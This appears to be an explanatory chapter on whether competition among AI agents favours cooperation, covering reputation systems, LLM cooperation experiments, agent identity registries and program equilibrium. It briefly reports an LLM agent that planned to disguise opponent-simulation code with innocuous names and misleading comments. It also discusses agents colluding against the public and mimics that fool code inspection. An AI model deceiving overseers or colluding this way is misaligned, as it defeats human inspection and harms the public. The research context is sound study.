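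When preferences are visible, however, selection doesn't always favour kindness. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, found that in almost every game, selection favours some departure from wanting only one's own material payoff. The departure might be a sense of fairness. If one person proposes how to split money and another can reject the split, leaving both with nothing, the proposer will offer more to someone known to hate unfair offers. But a known taste for revenge can also win concessions. AIs that could read one another's motives would escape mutual defection more easily, but they might also have reason to become intimidating.

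### When like meets like

Consideration for others can also spread when nobody can see anyone's preferences, provided that people with similar values tend to meet. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, worked out how much consideration to expect. Write π(x, y) for the material payoff to someone who does x when their partner does y. An agent of the type they call *Homo moralis* maximises

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

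The agent weighs its own payoff against the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. The weight on the second payoff is κ, the degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is purely selfish, while one with κ = 1 follows a version of Kant's rule to act only as one could want everyone to act. According to *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, this type of preference came out of the mathematical analysis.

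The "index of assortativity", σ, is the probability that someone with very rare values meets a partner who shares them, rather than a typical member of the population. Under random mixing, σ is 0. Alger and Weibull (2012) point out in a longer version of *Homo Moralis* that σ rises if partners may have inherited their values from the same parent or teacher, or if people deal mainly with neighbours or members of their own religion. Their main result is that selection favours a degree of morality exactly equal to σ.

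An invented case shows how this works. Two people meet, and each decides how many hours to spend helping the other. An hour of help is worth 10 to the person who receives it. Giving x hours costs the helper x², because each extra hour is more tiring than the one before. So π(x, y) = 10y − x², and an agent with morality κ maximises

(1 − κ) × 10y + 10κx − x²

The best choice is to give x = 5κ hours, whatever the partner does. If σ is 0.2, the stable degree of morality κ is also 0.2, and everyone gives one hour. Each person then gains 10 and loses 1, for a net gain of 9.

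Now suppose a rare selfish person gives nothing. Four times in five, this person meets a typical helper and receives 10. The rest of the time, the partner is equally selfish and gives nothing. The average is 8, which is less than 9, so selfishness doesn't spread. A rare person who gives two hours also averages 8, from 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 in help received minus a cost of 4. One hour is best because selection effectively counts only a fifth of the benefit to a partner, as in Hamilton's rule.

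| How often like meets like (σ) | Hours each person gives | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 18.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 |

The best outcome they could all reach is five hours each, for a payoff of 25. Selection produces a much worse outcome unless agents nearly always meet others of their own type. Competition in this model does produce real consideration for others, but only in proportion to σ.

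The theorem needed a correction. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) describes a game in which the benefit depends mostly on whichever partner makes the greater effort. The supposedly stable residents each choose an effort of 1.5 and score 3.75. Newcomers who switch at random between 1.45 and 1.55 can invade because they score about 3.7512. Akdeniz and colleagues consider this failure fairly minor and repair it by restricting which newcomers the theorem covers. They also found that if agents may randomise in equilibrium, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism with a weight of σ on the other person's payoff. In the helping example, an altruist with a weight of 0.2 also gives one hour, so the two kinds of agent behave identically there. The two accounts differ over whether selection produces people who ask what would happen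 if everyone acted as they do, or people who care about their partner.

It is less clear that the theory explains human morality. Akdeniz and colleagues call the evidence across species "mixed at best". Humans don't stand out from other animals in how often genetic relatives interact, though culture gives them extra ways to sort themselves into groups. The theory also assumes that people can't see what others want, but humans are unusually good at working this out. And their morality extends to people they have no special connection with.

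### Who gets included

These results are encouraging for cooperation among AIs. If AI agents deal mostly with copies of themselves, σ in those dealings is close to 1, and the theory predicts that they will treat each other very considerately.

An AI dealing with a human is never dealing with its own kind, so considerate AIs gain nothing from one another's consideration in those dealings, and σ is effectively 0. If the helping example carried over, an AI would give its copies nearly five hours and humans none, unless it couldn't tell them apart or the humans could repay it. Millidge and Hendrycks therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Both think AIs may cooperate well with one another, and neither has a mechanism that guarantees that this cooperation will include humans.

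Millidge's condition of roughly equal power is a problem for care for the weak, which is among the values people most want to see survive. Cooperation pays among those who can return a favour or withhold one, and infants, the very ill and farm animals can do neither. Humans have built larger and larger systems of cooperation without extending them to cows. Millidge also points out that an agent stronger than any single rival can still be weaker than all of them together, so individually weak parties can have power if they combine. That helps people as long as they jointly control something that AIs need.

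A cooperative group can also do great harm to outsiders. Hendrycks's example is chimpanzees, which often help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy.

Millidge's critics have pointed out the same gap in several ways. One compares AI societies to corporations. Companies usefully have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only companies would be dead. Machines could likewise trade, form alliances and trust each other without experiencing anything, like the mindless economy in Bostrom's outsourcing story.

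Other critics distinguish valuing friendship from finding it useful. Someone who cooperates only for personal benefit will stop when the benefit ends, however warm the relationship looked. A strategic agent can see that allies and practice are useful without feeling affection or enjoying play. On this view, evolution gave humans real affection partly because they couldn't plan well enough to do without it, so more capable agents might get the benefits of friendship without the feeling. Millidge's own worry about unlimited computation is similar.

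Kindness and curiosity may well beat having no social instincts at all, but that doesn't make them the best strategy for a mind that can copy itself onto every computer it acquires. Evolution could perhaps have solved even the problems our ancestors faced with quite different drives. One critic suggests that other tool-using social animals might have instincts that differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's.

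The strongest evidence for Millidge's view is that people are kind even to those who can't return it, as when they give to strangers or campaign for animals. Competition evidently allowed this, even if nobody can say exactly why. But a critic might say the habit has survived because humans have so far competed mainly with other humans, who share it. Faster and more flexible rivals could exploit people who cooperate when it doesn't benefit them. A careful version of Millidge's view can accept much of this criticism. Competition produced things we call good in humans and may do so again, but not reliably.

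AIs also don't have to learn kindness through competition. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of ideas about charity and justice, and Millidge thinks they understand these ideas very well. He suggests making as many AIs as possible share at least some decent values, so that the majority have reason to unite against a dangerous minority. He would also like people to participate directly in AI societies, perhaps through devices that connect brains to computers. These devices would let humans communicate faster, but they wouldn't by themselves give AIs a reason to listen. A decent majority would also still have to compete with AIs that devote no resources to looking after people.

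## When does a good reputation pay?

An agent that can't see a stranger's motives may still know how the stranger has treated others. If agents prefer to help those who have helped others, a generous agent can recover what it gave up through help from third parties, even if it never meets the same partner twice. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. It needs good records, but not the visible preferences or the meetings between similar agents that the models in the last section relied on.

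### How often must a record be known?

The standard model is the donation game. Agents meet in random pairs, and one of each pair, the donor, can either give the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself or do nothing. Everyone plays several rounds, sometimes as donor and sometimes as recipient, always with new partners. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when helping raises the donor's total payoff.

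In their simplest version, an agent has a good record if it helped the last time it was a donor and a bad record if it refused. Donors know any given recipient's record with probability q, and they help unless they know that it is bad. Suppose everyone else follows this policy and one agent considers refusing. It saves c, but it then has a bad record until its next turn as donor. On average it will be a recipient once in that time, and with probability q it will miss out on b. Helping is therefore the better choice if

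qb > c, or equivalently q > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, donors must know their partners' records more than a third of the time. The condition looks like Hamilton's rule, with the chance of knowing someone's record in place of genetic relatedness.

The game must also last more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds on average, which is five rounds if donors know half of all records and eleven if they know 40%. And enough agents must act on records. If only a fraction x do so and the rest always refuse to help, a good record is worth only qxb. Even in a very long game, x must then exceed c/(qb), or two-thirds when q is one half. Reputation can therefore sustain cooperation among agents who already use it, but a few such agents will lose in a population that always refuses.

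Reputation is less effective at sustaining cooperation in large groups. In one set of simulations by Nowak and Sigmund, about ten randomly chosen agents saw each act. Cooperative strategies made up an average of 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. AI agents could largely avoid this problem, because publishing a record takes almost no effort and a program can immediately look up any of a million records, but they would still have to agree on what the records mean.

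### Excusing those who refuse cheats

The simple scoring rule is flawed because it gives a donor who refuses a known cheat the same bad record as one who refuses an honest agent. Whenever qb exceeds c, donors therefore do better to help everyone, including cheats. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/2, for example, refusing a cheat saves 1 now but loses 1.5 later.

Agents who help indiscriminately can therefore become more common, and cheats can then exploit them. In long simulations, Nowak and Sigmund saw endless cycles in which discerning agents displaced cheats, indiscriminate helpers slowly replaced the discerning agents, and the cheats returned. Accidents make things worse because an honest agent that fails to help once gets a bad record, and so does anyone who then refuses to help it. Later theorists found that scoring can't keep cooperation stable once such errors occur, according to *Social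 norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*.

One solution is to excuse refusals that the recipient deserved. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) describes how Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for rules that do this. A rule for judging donors can depend on the donor's record, the recipient's record and whether the donor helped. That makes eight situations, and a rule can assign the donor a good or bad record in each, so there are 256 possible rules. A donor's decision whether to help can depend on the two records, which allows 16 policies. Of the 4,096 combinations of rule and policy, Ohtsuki and Iwasa found only eight that sustain cooperation and that no other strategy can invade. The rules in these "leading eight" assign the same record in five of the eight situations.

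| Donor's record | Recipient's record | New record if the donor helps | New record if the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Rules differ | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Rules differ | Rules differ |

A reputable donor can now refuse a cheat and keep a good record, while a cheat can recover by helping someone reputable. One of the eight rules, stern judging, emerged in a model where groups as well as individuals compete (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006, *Stern-Judging*). It gives a good record to anyone who helps people with good records or refuses people with bad ones, and a bad record to everyone else. In the example above, a donor who helps a cheat now loses 1 at once and another 1.5 in missed help, while a donor who refuses loses nothing.

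These rules require more information than scoring does. To judge a refusal, an observer has to know the record of the person refused, which depends on whom that person refused before. People seem to find this difficult. In laboratory games that Nowak and Sigmund review, players shown full histories behaved much like players who saw only a score. Players who had justly refused a cheat gave more in the next round, apparently because they expected others to hold the refusal against them.

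### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on everyone else's record, as if a central authority had assigned it. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that this assumption matters because observers who see different events, or misread the same event, form different opinions of the same agent and then disagree about everyone who deals with that agent.

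Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob, who is a cheat. Carol knows Bob is a cheat and approves of Ann's refusal, but Dan thinks Bob is honest and gives Ann a bad record. When Carol later helps Ann, Dan applies stern judging and gives Carol a bad record too. Because of his mistake about Bob, Dan no longer helps Ann or Carol, who are both honest.

Christian Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations with such private and faulty opinions in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). Most of the leading eight were no longer stable. Even when one did evolve, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably.

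Later theorists have looked for fixes, such as grading reputations on a finer scale than good and bad. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* examines this approach. Gossip might help people agree on reputations, but it can also spread lies. Harsher norms may survive errors better without being any fairer. In one computer tournament with errors of perception and few rounds, the winner was shunning, a rule Nowak and Sigmund call "grossly unfair". It gives a bad record to anyone who meets a bad recipient, whatever they do.

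AI agents could avoid private disagreements by consulting one shared ledger, though an error in it would mislead all of them at once. Two agents built on different models could still read the same entry and disagree about whom to trust. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked language models to judge donors and found that they apply different norms. Some judge only whether the donor helped, while others excuse a donor for refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation. The judgments also vary with names and context.

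### What a good record is worth on eBay

On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, and anyone can see the totals. Honest sellers tend to have better ratings, but they may also be more experienced or write better descriptions, so comparing prices across sellers doesn't isolate the value of the ratings themselves.

Paul Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006). An established dealer with a very good record sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more from the established name. In a second comparison, between relatively new sellers, one or two negative ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay.

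An 8% premium is substantial for a trader with thin margins. If honest dealing adds 5% to a seller's costs, the premium more than covers it, but if it adds 15%, the seller needs another reason to be honest. The experiment compared a long good record with no record, however, so the premium also reflects how long the seller has been trading. The second comparison suggests that a new seller could cheat once or twice without getting lower prices afterward. The dealer sold only postcards, and buyers may be more careful with more expensive goods.

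### Reputation among language models

Researchers have begun to run similar games with AI agents built on large language models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, put 12 agents in each population and gave each agent 10 units of a resource. The recipient received twice what the donor gave up. Donors could see how the recipient had acted in its last turn as donor, how the agent it faced in that turn had acted before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each model.

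Only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations grew more cooperative on average. All five GPT-4o populations became slightly less generous, and in several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations cooperation began and then collapsed. Even with Claude, cooperation grew in only three of the five runs. In those three, agents gave away at least 50% of their resources on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This fits the theory's prediction that reputation needs a critical mass of cooperators to work, although five runs is a very small sample.

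When Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend their own resources to reduce a recipient's, populations of Claude agents rarely used the option and became richer. Gemini agents used it in about 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

It isn't clear that selection caused Claude's improvement. New agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read, so generosity might have risen even if generous agents had no advantage. In terms of the Price equation, the experiment doesn't separate the covariance term, which measures selection, from the transmission term. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a neutral condition without selection for this reason.

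All three models are now old, and their ranking hasn't lasted. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also used populations of 12 under selection, and GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models tested. The games differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the behavior of a company's earlier models is evidently a poor guide to how its next one will behave.

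The clearest success for reputation comes from Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. They told agents to pursue their own long-term interest in a donation game that had no fixed end and never paired the same two agents twice. In one condition, only the two participants knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient also posted a public message about the donor, ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

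| Model | Donors who helped, without gossip | Donors who helped, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The lower figures in the right-hand column are uncertain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points over five runs, but six of the eight models went from never helping to helping most of the time. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appear to have cooperated because it increased their own rewards. They helped less when future rewards counted for less, and mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, even with gossip. Some chat models kept helping when it no longer increased their rewards.

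Zhu and colleagues also tried to break the system by adding an agent that always refused to help and never posted, but the others helped it less and less. With most models, two agents that always refused, praised each other and smeared everyone else still did worse than the honest agents. Replacing the messages with a bare 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had agreed on what the digits meant, and even then several models did worse than with full messages.

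Reputation did less well in a broader comparison. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, first with no mechanism to support cooperation and then with one of four: repeated play with the same partner, reputation (records of a new partner's past play), a mediator that plays on the agents' behalf, or contracts for payments between players. Without a mechanism, all the models defected. Contracts and mediators worked best, and reputation led to much less cooperation than repeated play. Giving agents deeper records, which included how a partner's past partners had behaved, did more harm than good.

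That is a difficulty for the leading eight, which need this deeper information, and it conflicts with the earlier experiment, where cooperation weakened when agents could see only one step back. One possible reason is that Tewolde and colleagues had different models play one another, and these may not have read the records in the same way. Another is that gossip gives agents a verdict along with the facts. But when the researchers simulated selection for high payoffs, cooperation became more common under the four mechanisms taken together, which is what making good values competitive requires.

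### New names, shared names and changed models

In these experiments every agent kept one name and one underlying model throughout. Software outside the laboratory need not do either.

In the donation game, donors help anyone whose record they don't know, so an agent that can take a new name after each refusal saves its 1 every time and still gets help. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem among people on the internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they have earned a record. With b = 3 and c = 1, missing out on help once is enough to make a new name unprofitable. But honest newcomers get the same poor treatment, and Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can do much better in a large population where names are free and players sometimes make mistakes.

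Distrusting newcomers does more harm as their share of the population grows. If a population of agents doubles every week and none retire, half of them are always less than a week old, so a rule of distrusting newcomers would put half of the population at a disadvantage.

A cheat can also use many false names at once and have them vouch for one another, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The agents in the gossip experiment coped with two liars. An attacker with cheap computing could create thousands of lying identities, and the honest agents' own experience would then make up a tiny part of the evidence.

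Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to make names scarce. The first is an entry fee, which lets others trust newcomers at once but shuts out those who can't afford it. The second is for an authority to issue each person a single free pseudonym that can't be replaced. This works for people because they can be counted, but it is much less clear what counts as one AI agent.

Many copies may share a name, which builds up a record quickly and makes strangers more likely to know it, raising q. But each user of the name can exploit a reputation that others built. Suppose 10,000 customers each use a copy that trades under the same name. If one customer tells their copy to cheat, that customer gains 1. Even if the customers together lose 3 in future help, the cheating customer's share of the loss is 0.0003. Giving each copy its own name would avoid this, but then many copies would finish their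 work and disappear before anyone had learned their records.

A model can also change after it has built a record. Its developer may replace it with a new version, or its owner may give it different instructions or sell the account. If the record carries over, buyers may trust it even though the agent that earned it has changed. But wiping the record at every update makes honest developers face a newcomer's disadvantages repeatedly, and might lead them to delay updates that fix faults.

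These problems all concern who loses when a record is damaged. A record attached to a lasting person or company gives someone a reason to protect it. The record works best if it also shows which copy acted, which version that copy was running and whose instructions it followed.

### Identifiers and registries

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed something close to this in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have its own identifier, linked to information about the system as a whole. An investigator could then tell whether a fault was limited to one session or affected every copy. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), they added "identity binding", which ties an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company, and certification of claims about how an agent behaves. They also suggested channels for reporting incidents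 and ways to undo an agent's actions.

Working systems cover parts of this. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, an agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its provider, capabilities, version and instructions for connecting securely. The card helps others find the right agent, but the provider writes it, and it doesn't record how the agent has behaved. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for agents that use the Ethereum blockchain, has three public registries, for identities, client feedback and checks by independent validators. According to the proposal itself, fake identities could inflate an agent's feedback.

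A public registry should help with the disagreements that Hilbe and colleagues studied, since everyone can read the same entries. It does less against false names unless somebody checks who is behind them, and strict checks reduce privacy and give the checker power over who may trade. A small anonymous seller of postcards hardly needs such a check, but the case for tying an agent to a responsible company is much stronger when the agent manages other people's savings.

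### Good conduct where it is seen

A reputation system can reward care for those who can't return it, which is difficult with other forms of reciprocity. In experiments that Nowak and Sigmund describe, donors gave more to people who had recently donated to charity. If AI agents chose partners partly by how those partners treat humans or animals, kindness to the weak would bring in business. But that depends on what whoever is judging values. Firms in a price-fixing ring also value a partner with a reputation for keeping its word, and Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents that learn to cooperate may collude against the public.

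Even well-meaning judges can reward only the conduct they hear about. In the laboratory games, many people were more than twice as likely to donate when they knew that others would hear about it. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) similarly found that people contributed less to a shared good when they were anonymous. Many people still gave something when nobody would find out, so reputation wasn't their only motive. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) use the same comparison to test language models. They tell a model either that future partners will see its choice or that the choice is anonymous, and measure the difference in how often it cooperates.

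Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, modelled how honest strategies compete with hypocritical ones in a population where others usually see public acts and seldom see private ones. As a rough calculation, if b = 3 and c = 1 again, and others learn of 80% of public acts and 10% of private ones, refusing to help saves an agent 1 but loses it an average of 2.4 in public and only 0.3 in private. Everyone therefore helps in public, but an agent that also helps in private falls 0.7 behind a hypocrite each time it does so, and their public records look equally good.

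Harsher penalties can make up for rare detection. If others refused a known offender four times instead of once, an agent would lose 1.2 on average from a private refusal, and hypocrisy would no longer be to its advantage. But an honest agent with a false report against it would also lose 12 instead of 3, and false reports are easy to produce when identities are easy to create. More observation avoids that trade-off, as long as the agent can't tell which of its acts go unobserved. Even then, some harm would go unrecorded because the victims can't file a report or don't know what was done to them.

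## Does it help if agents can inspect one another?

Reputation does nothing about acts that nobody reports. A software agent could also reassure strangers by showing them its code, which governs what it does in private as well as in public. Agents have mutual transparency when they can inspect one another's code, weights or reasoning before they act. This also lets an agent base its choice on what it reads, so it can offer to cooperate with exactly those who will cooperate in return.

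### Cooperating with an exact copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code and then picks a move. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If only one submits it, the program defects and the other player gets at most 1. Two strangers can therefore cooperate in a single game without a court or a record of past conduct.

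But the programs have to match to the last character. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan (2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that one extra space would break the agreement, as would rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", which means the same thing. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

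### Cooperating by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that respond to what an opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects. As long as the axioms never prove anything false, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

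It is harder to see what happens when two FairBots meet. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so they might seem to wait for each other forever and then defect. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that they cooperate. Suppose that the axioms prove the sentence "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S. Löb's theorem then says that the axioms also prove S itself. Let S be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate with each other. The argument has four steps:

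1. Suppose that a proof of S exists.
2. Each FairBot's search would then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and S would be true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on how FairBot works, so the axioms can prove their conclusion, "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove S. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

The FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms. A real program can't search forever, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the approach to agents with limited resources. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since used a computer to check results of this kind line by line in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

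FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely defect and earn 5 points instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. To cooperate, their PrudentBot must also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

A more practical weakness of proof is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, the kind of program that runs today's AI systems (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*).

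### Cooperating by simulation

A program could run its opponent instead of proving what it will do. But if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by adding randomness. His program cooperates with a small probability e, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

Two copies of this program always cooperate. The first may simulate the second, which simulates the first, and so on, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation. The program simulating it then cooperates too, and so does every program further up the chain. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

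A pure defector gets 5 with probability e and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of

5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e

This is less than the 3 from cooperation whenever e is below one half. But an opponent that defects only occasionally can do better than a pure defector, because the simulation may show it cooperating just before it defects for real. If it defects at random with probability p, it averages

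3 + (3e − 1)p − (1 − e)p²

For small p, this is more than 3 if e is above one third. When e is 0.4, a pure defector averages 2.6, but a program that defects one time in six averages about 3.02. With these payoffs, e should therefore be no more than one third.

A smaller e makes the program harder to exploit and helps it spread, but requires more computing. Against a pure defector, the simulating program averages 1 − e, slightly less than the 1 that defectors get from one another. In a population of simulators and pure defectors who meet at random, the simulators grow faster than the defectors only if their share exceeds e/(2 − 3e).

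| e | Average number of simulations when copies meet | What a pure defector gets | Share simulators need in order to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.4 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 27% |

Simulation works even on an opponent that nobody understands, as long as the program can run it. But the opponent must not be able to tell a simulation from the real game, or it could cooperate when simulated and defect when the game is real.

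Simulation is harder in groups of more than two. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and every simulation starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. If e is below one half, the simulations multiply and may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop.

Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. PrudentBot also cooperates with both if it tolerates the simulator's small chance of cooperating with a defector. Designers who have never met can therefore choose different methods and their programs can still cooperate, though none of these programs can cooperate with the exact-copy program.

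### Can language models read and write such programs?

Early tournaments were discouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in a 2013 contest ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Oesterheld told Filan about a contest from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. Oesterheld recalled that the winner contained those words but defected.

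Language models are much better at reading programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. All the programs came from a public library, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

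Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. They instructed some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents could revise their programs over ten rounds after seeing their opponent's previous code. The deceptive and purely score-maximising agents exploited the cooperative ones only a little.

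The researchers then used the average scores to calculate which type would spread under selection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game, where agents collect coins on a grid, the score-maximisers took over completely. Inspection may not fully explain the cooperation that survived, because the programs mostly stopped analysing each other's code after the first round, and the agents adapted to what they had already seen of their opponents.

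One deceptive agent in the coin game planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide the prediction behind harmless-looking names. Its written plan was to avoid any mention of simulation in the code and to describe the program in comments as a slightly improved version of a simple rule, which would have misled anyone who trusted the comments.

In a smaller experiment, pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, although their code didn't match exactly. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, which could produce much of that cooperation even if the programs never read each other's code.

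Glass replaces code with plain English. In each round, one player either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. A language model first reads both players' written strategies and works out what the deciding player's strategy implies. Nine strategies competed. The winner, Mirror, shares with anyone who would share with it. Selfish, which never shares, came last, and only Generous, which always shares, gave it anything. Glass chose all nine strategies and only one was purely selfish, so the ranking is weak evidence of how they would do among mostly defectors.

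Written strategies avoid the problem of the extra space, since a language model can recognise the same policy in different words. But it can misread a policy. The more money a player has, the less it values extra money, so with 60 units at stake, the recipient of a share gains about five times as much value as the giver loses. An agent whose kindness others overlook therefore loses far more than an agent that occasionally shares by mistake, which gives cooperative agents a strong reason to be easy to understand.

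Even partial information may help. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate.

### Secret handshakes and mimics

In the models of visible preferences, cooperators who can recognise one another spread through a population of defectors. Even a signal that takes no effort to send, such as a particular word, is enough if those who use it cooperate with anyone else who uses it and defect against everyone who doesn't.

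*Efficiency in evolutionary games*, a 1990 paper by the economist Arthur Robson, calls this a "secret handshake". It shows how, in games with several stable outcomes, signallers can displace a population stuck in a worse one. Once they have reached the better outcome, a mimic has nothing to gain, because departing from a stable outcome doesn't pay.

In the prisoner's dilemma, however, mutual cooperation isn't stable without some way to punish defectors. Suppose signallers make up 90% of the population and a mimic appears that shows the signal but always defects. The signallers average 2.8, while the mimic averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Mimics spread until almost everyone shows the signal and nobody cooperates. A new signal can then start the process again.

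Inspection can stop this cycle if agents can pass only by behaving in the way it is meant to detect. A mimic that copies the whole exact-copy program will cooperate, so it is no longer a mimic, but one that copies only a keyword, a comment or a brand name can still defect.

Imperfect inspection can still give honest agents a large advantage over mimics. As a rough calculation, suppose that nearly everyone in a population is honest. Agents read each other's code, cooperate with those they judge to be honest, and are wrong 12% of the time, like o4-mini on its best test. Two honest agents then score about 2.87 each on average, while a mimic that gets past 12% of inspections averages 1.48.

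But selection also favors mimics that are better at getting past inspections, so inspectors would have to improve along with them. In this example, mimics would gain the advantage once they fooled about 47% of inspectors. The programs in the benchmark weren't written to deceive readers, so the 88% success rate there may be optimistic.

Duclaux and colleagues study agents that have only partial information about their opponents, such as which family of models they belong to. Each program receives probabilities for which program it faces, rather than its opponent's code. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more precise information increased both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that selection produced.

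Unconditionally kind agents do less well when others can inspect them. Generous came second to last in Glass's tournament, partly because three of the conditional strategies took from it. One of them did so because agents who share with everyone help exploiters survive. PrudentBot also defects against agents that always cooperate. If nobody penalised indiscriminate kindness, it could spread until defectors had plenty of victims, as in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations of reputation. But a rule against it also punishes agents for helping people who can't or won't repay them.

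Another of Glass's strategies, Chivalry, treats each agent the way that agent would treat someone who shares unconditionally. Taking from one generous agent brings a small gain, but each Chivalry agent that then refuses to share imposes a loss about five times as large. Exploitation is therefore worthwhile only if there are more than about five generous victims for every Chivalry agent. This could make care for the weak competitive if would-be exploiters still need something from the agents who protect the weak.

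### Is the inspected program the one that is running?

A dishonest agent could show its partner one program and run another. Secure hardware can help prevent this through remote attestation. When a protected chip loads a program, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The partner sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash together with a secret key. The partner then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it inspected. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature.

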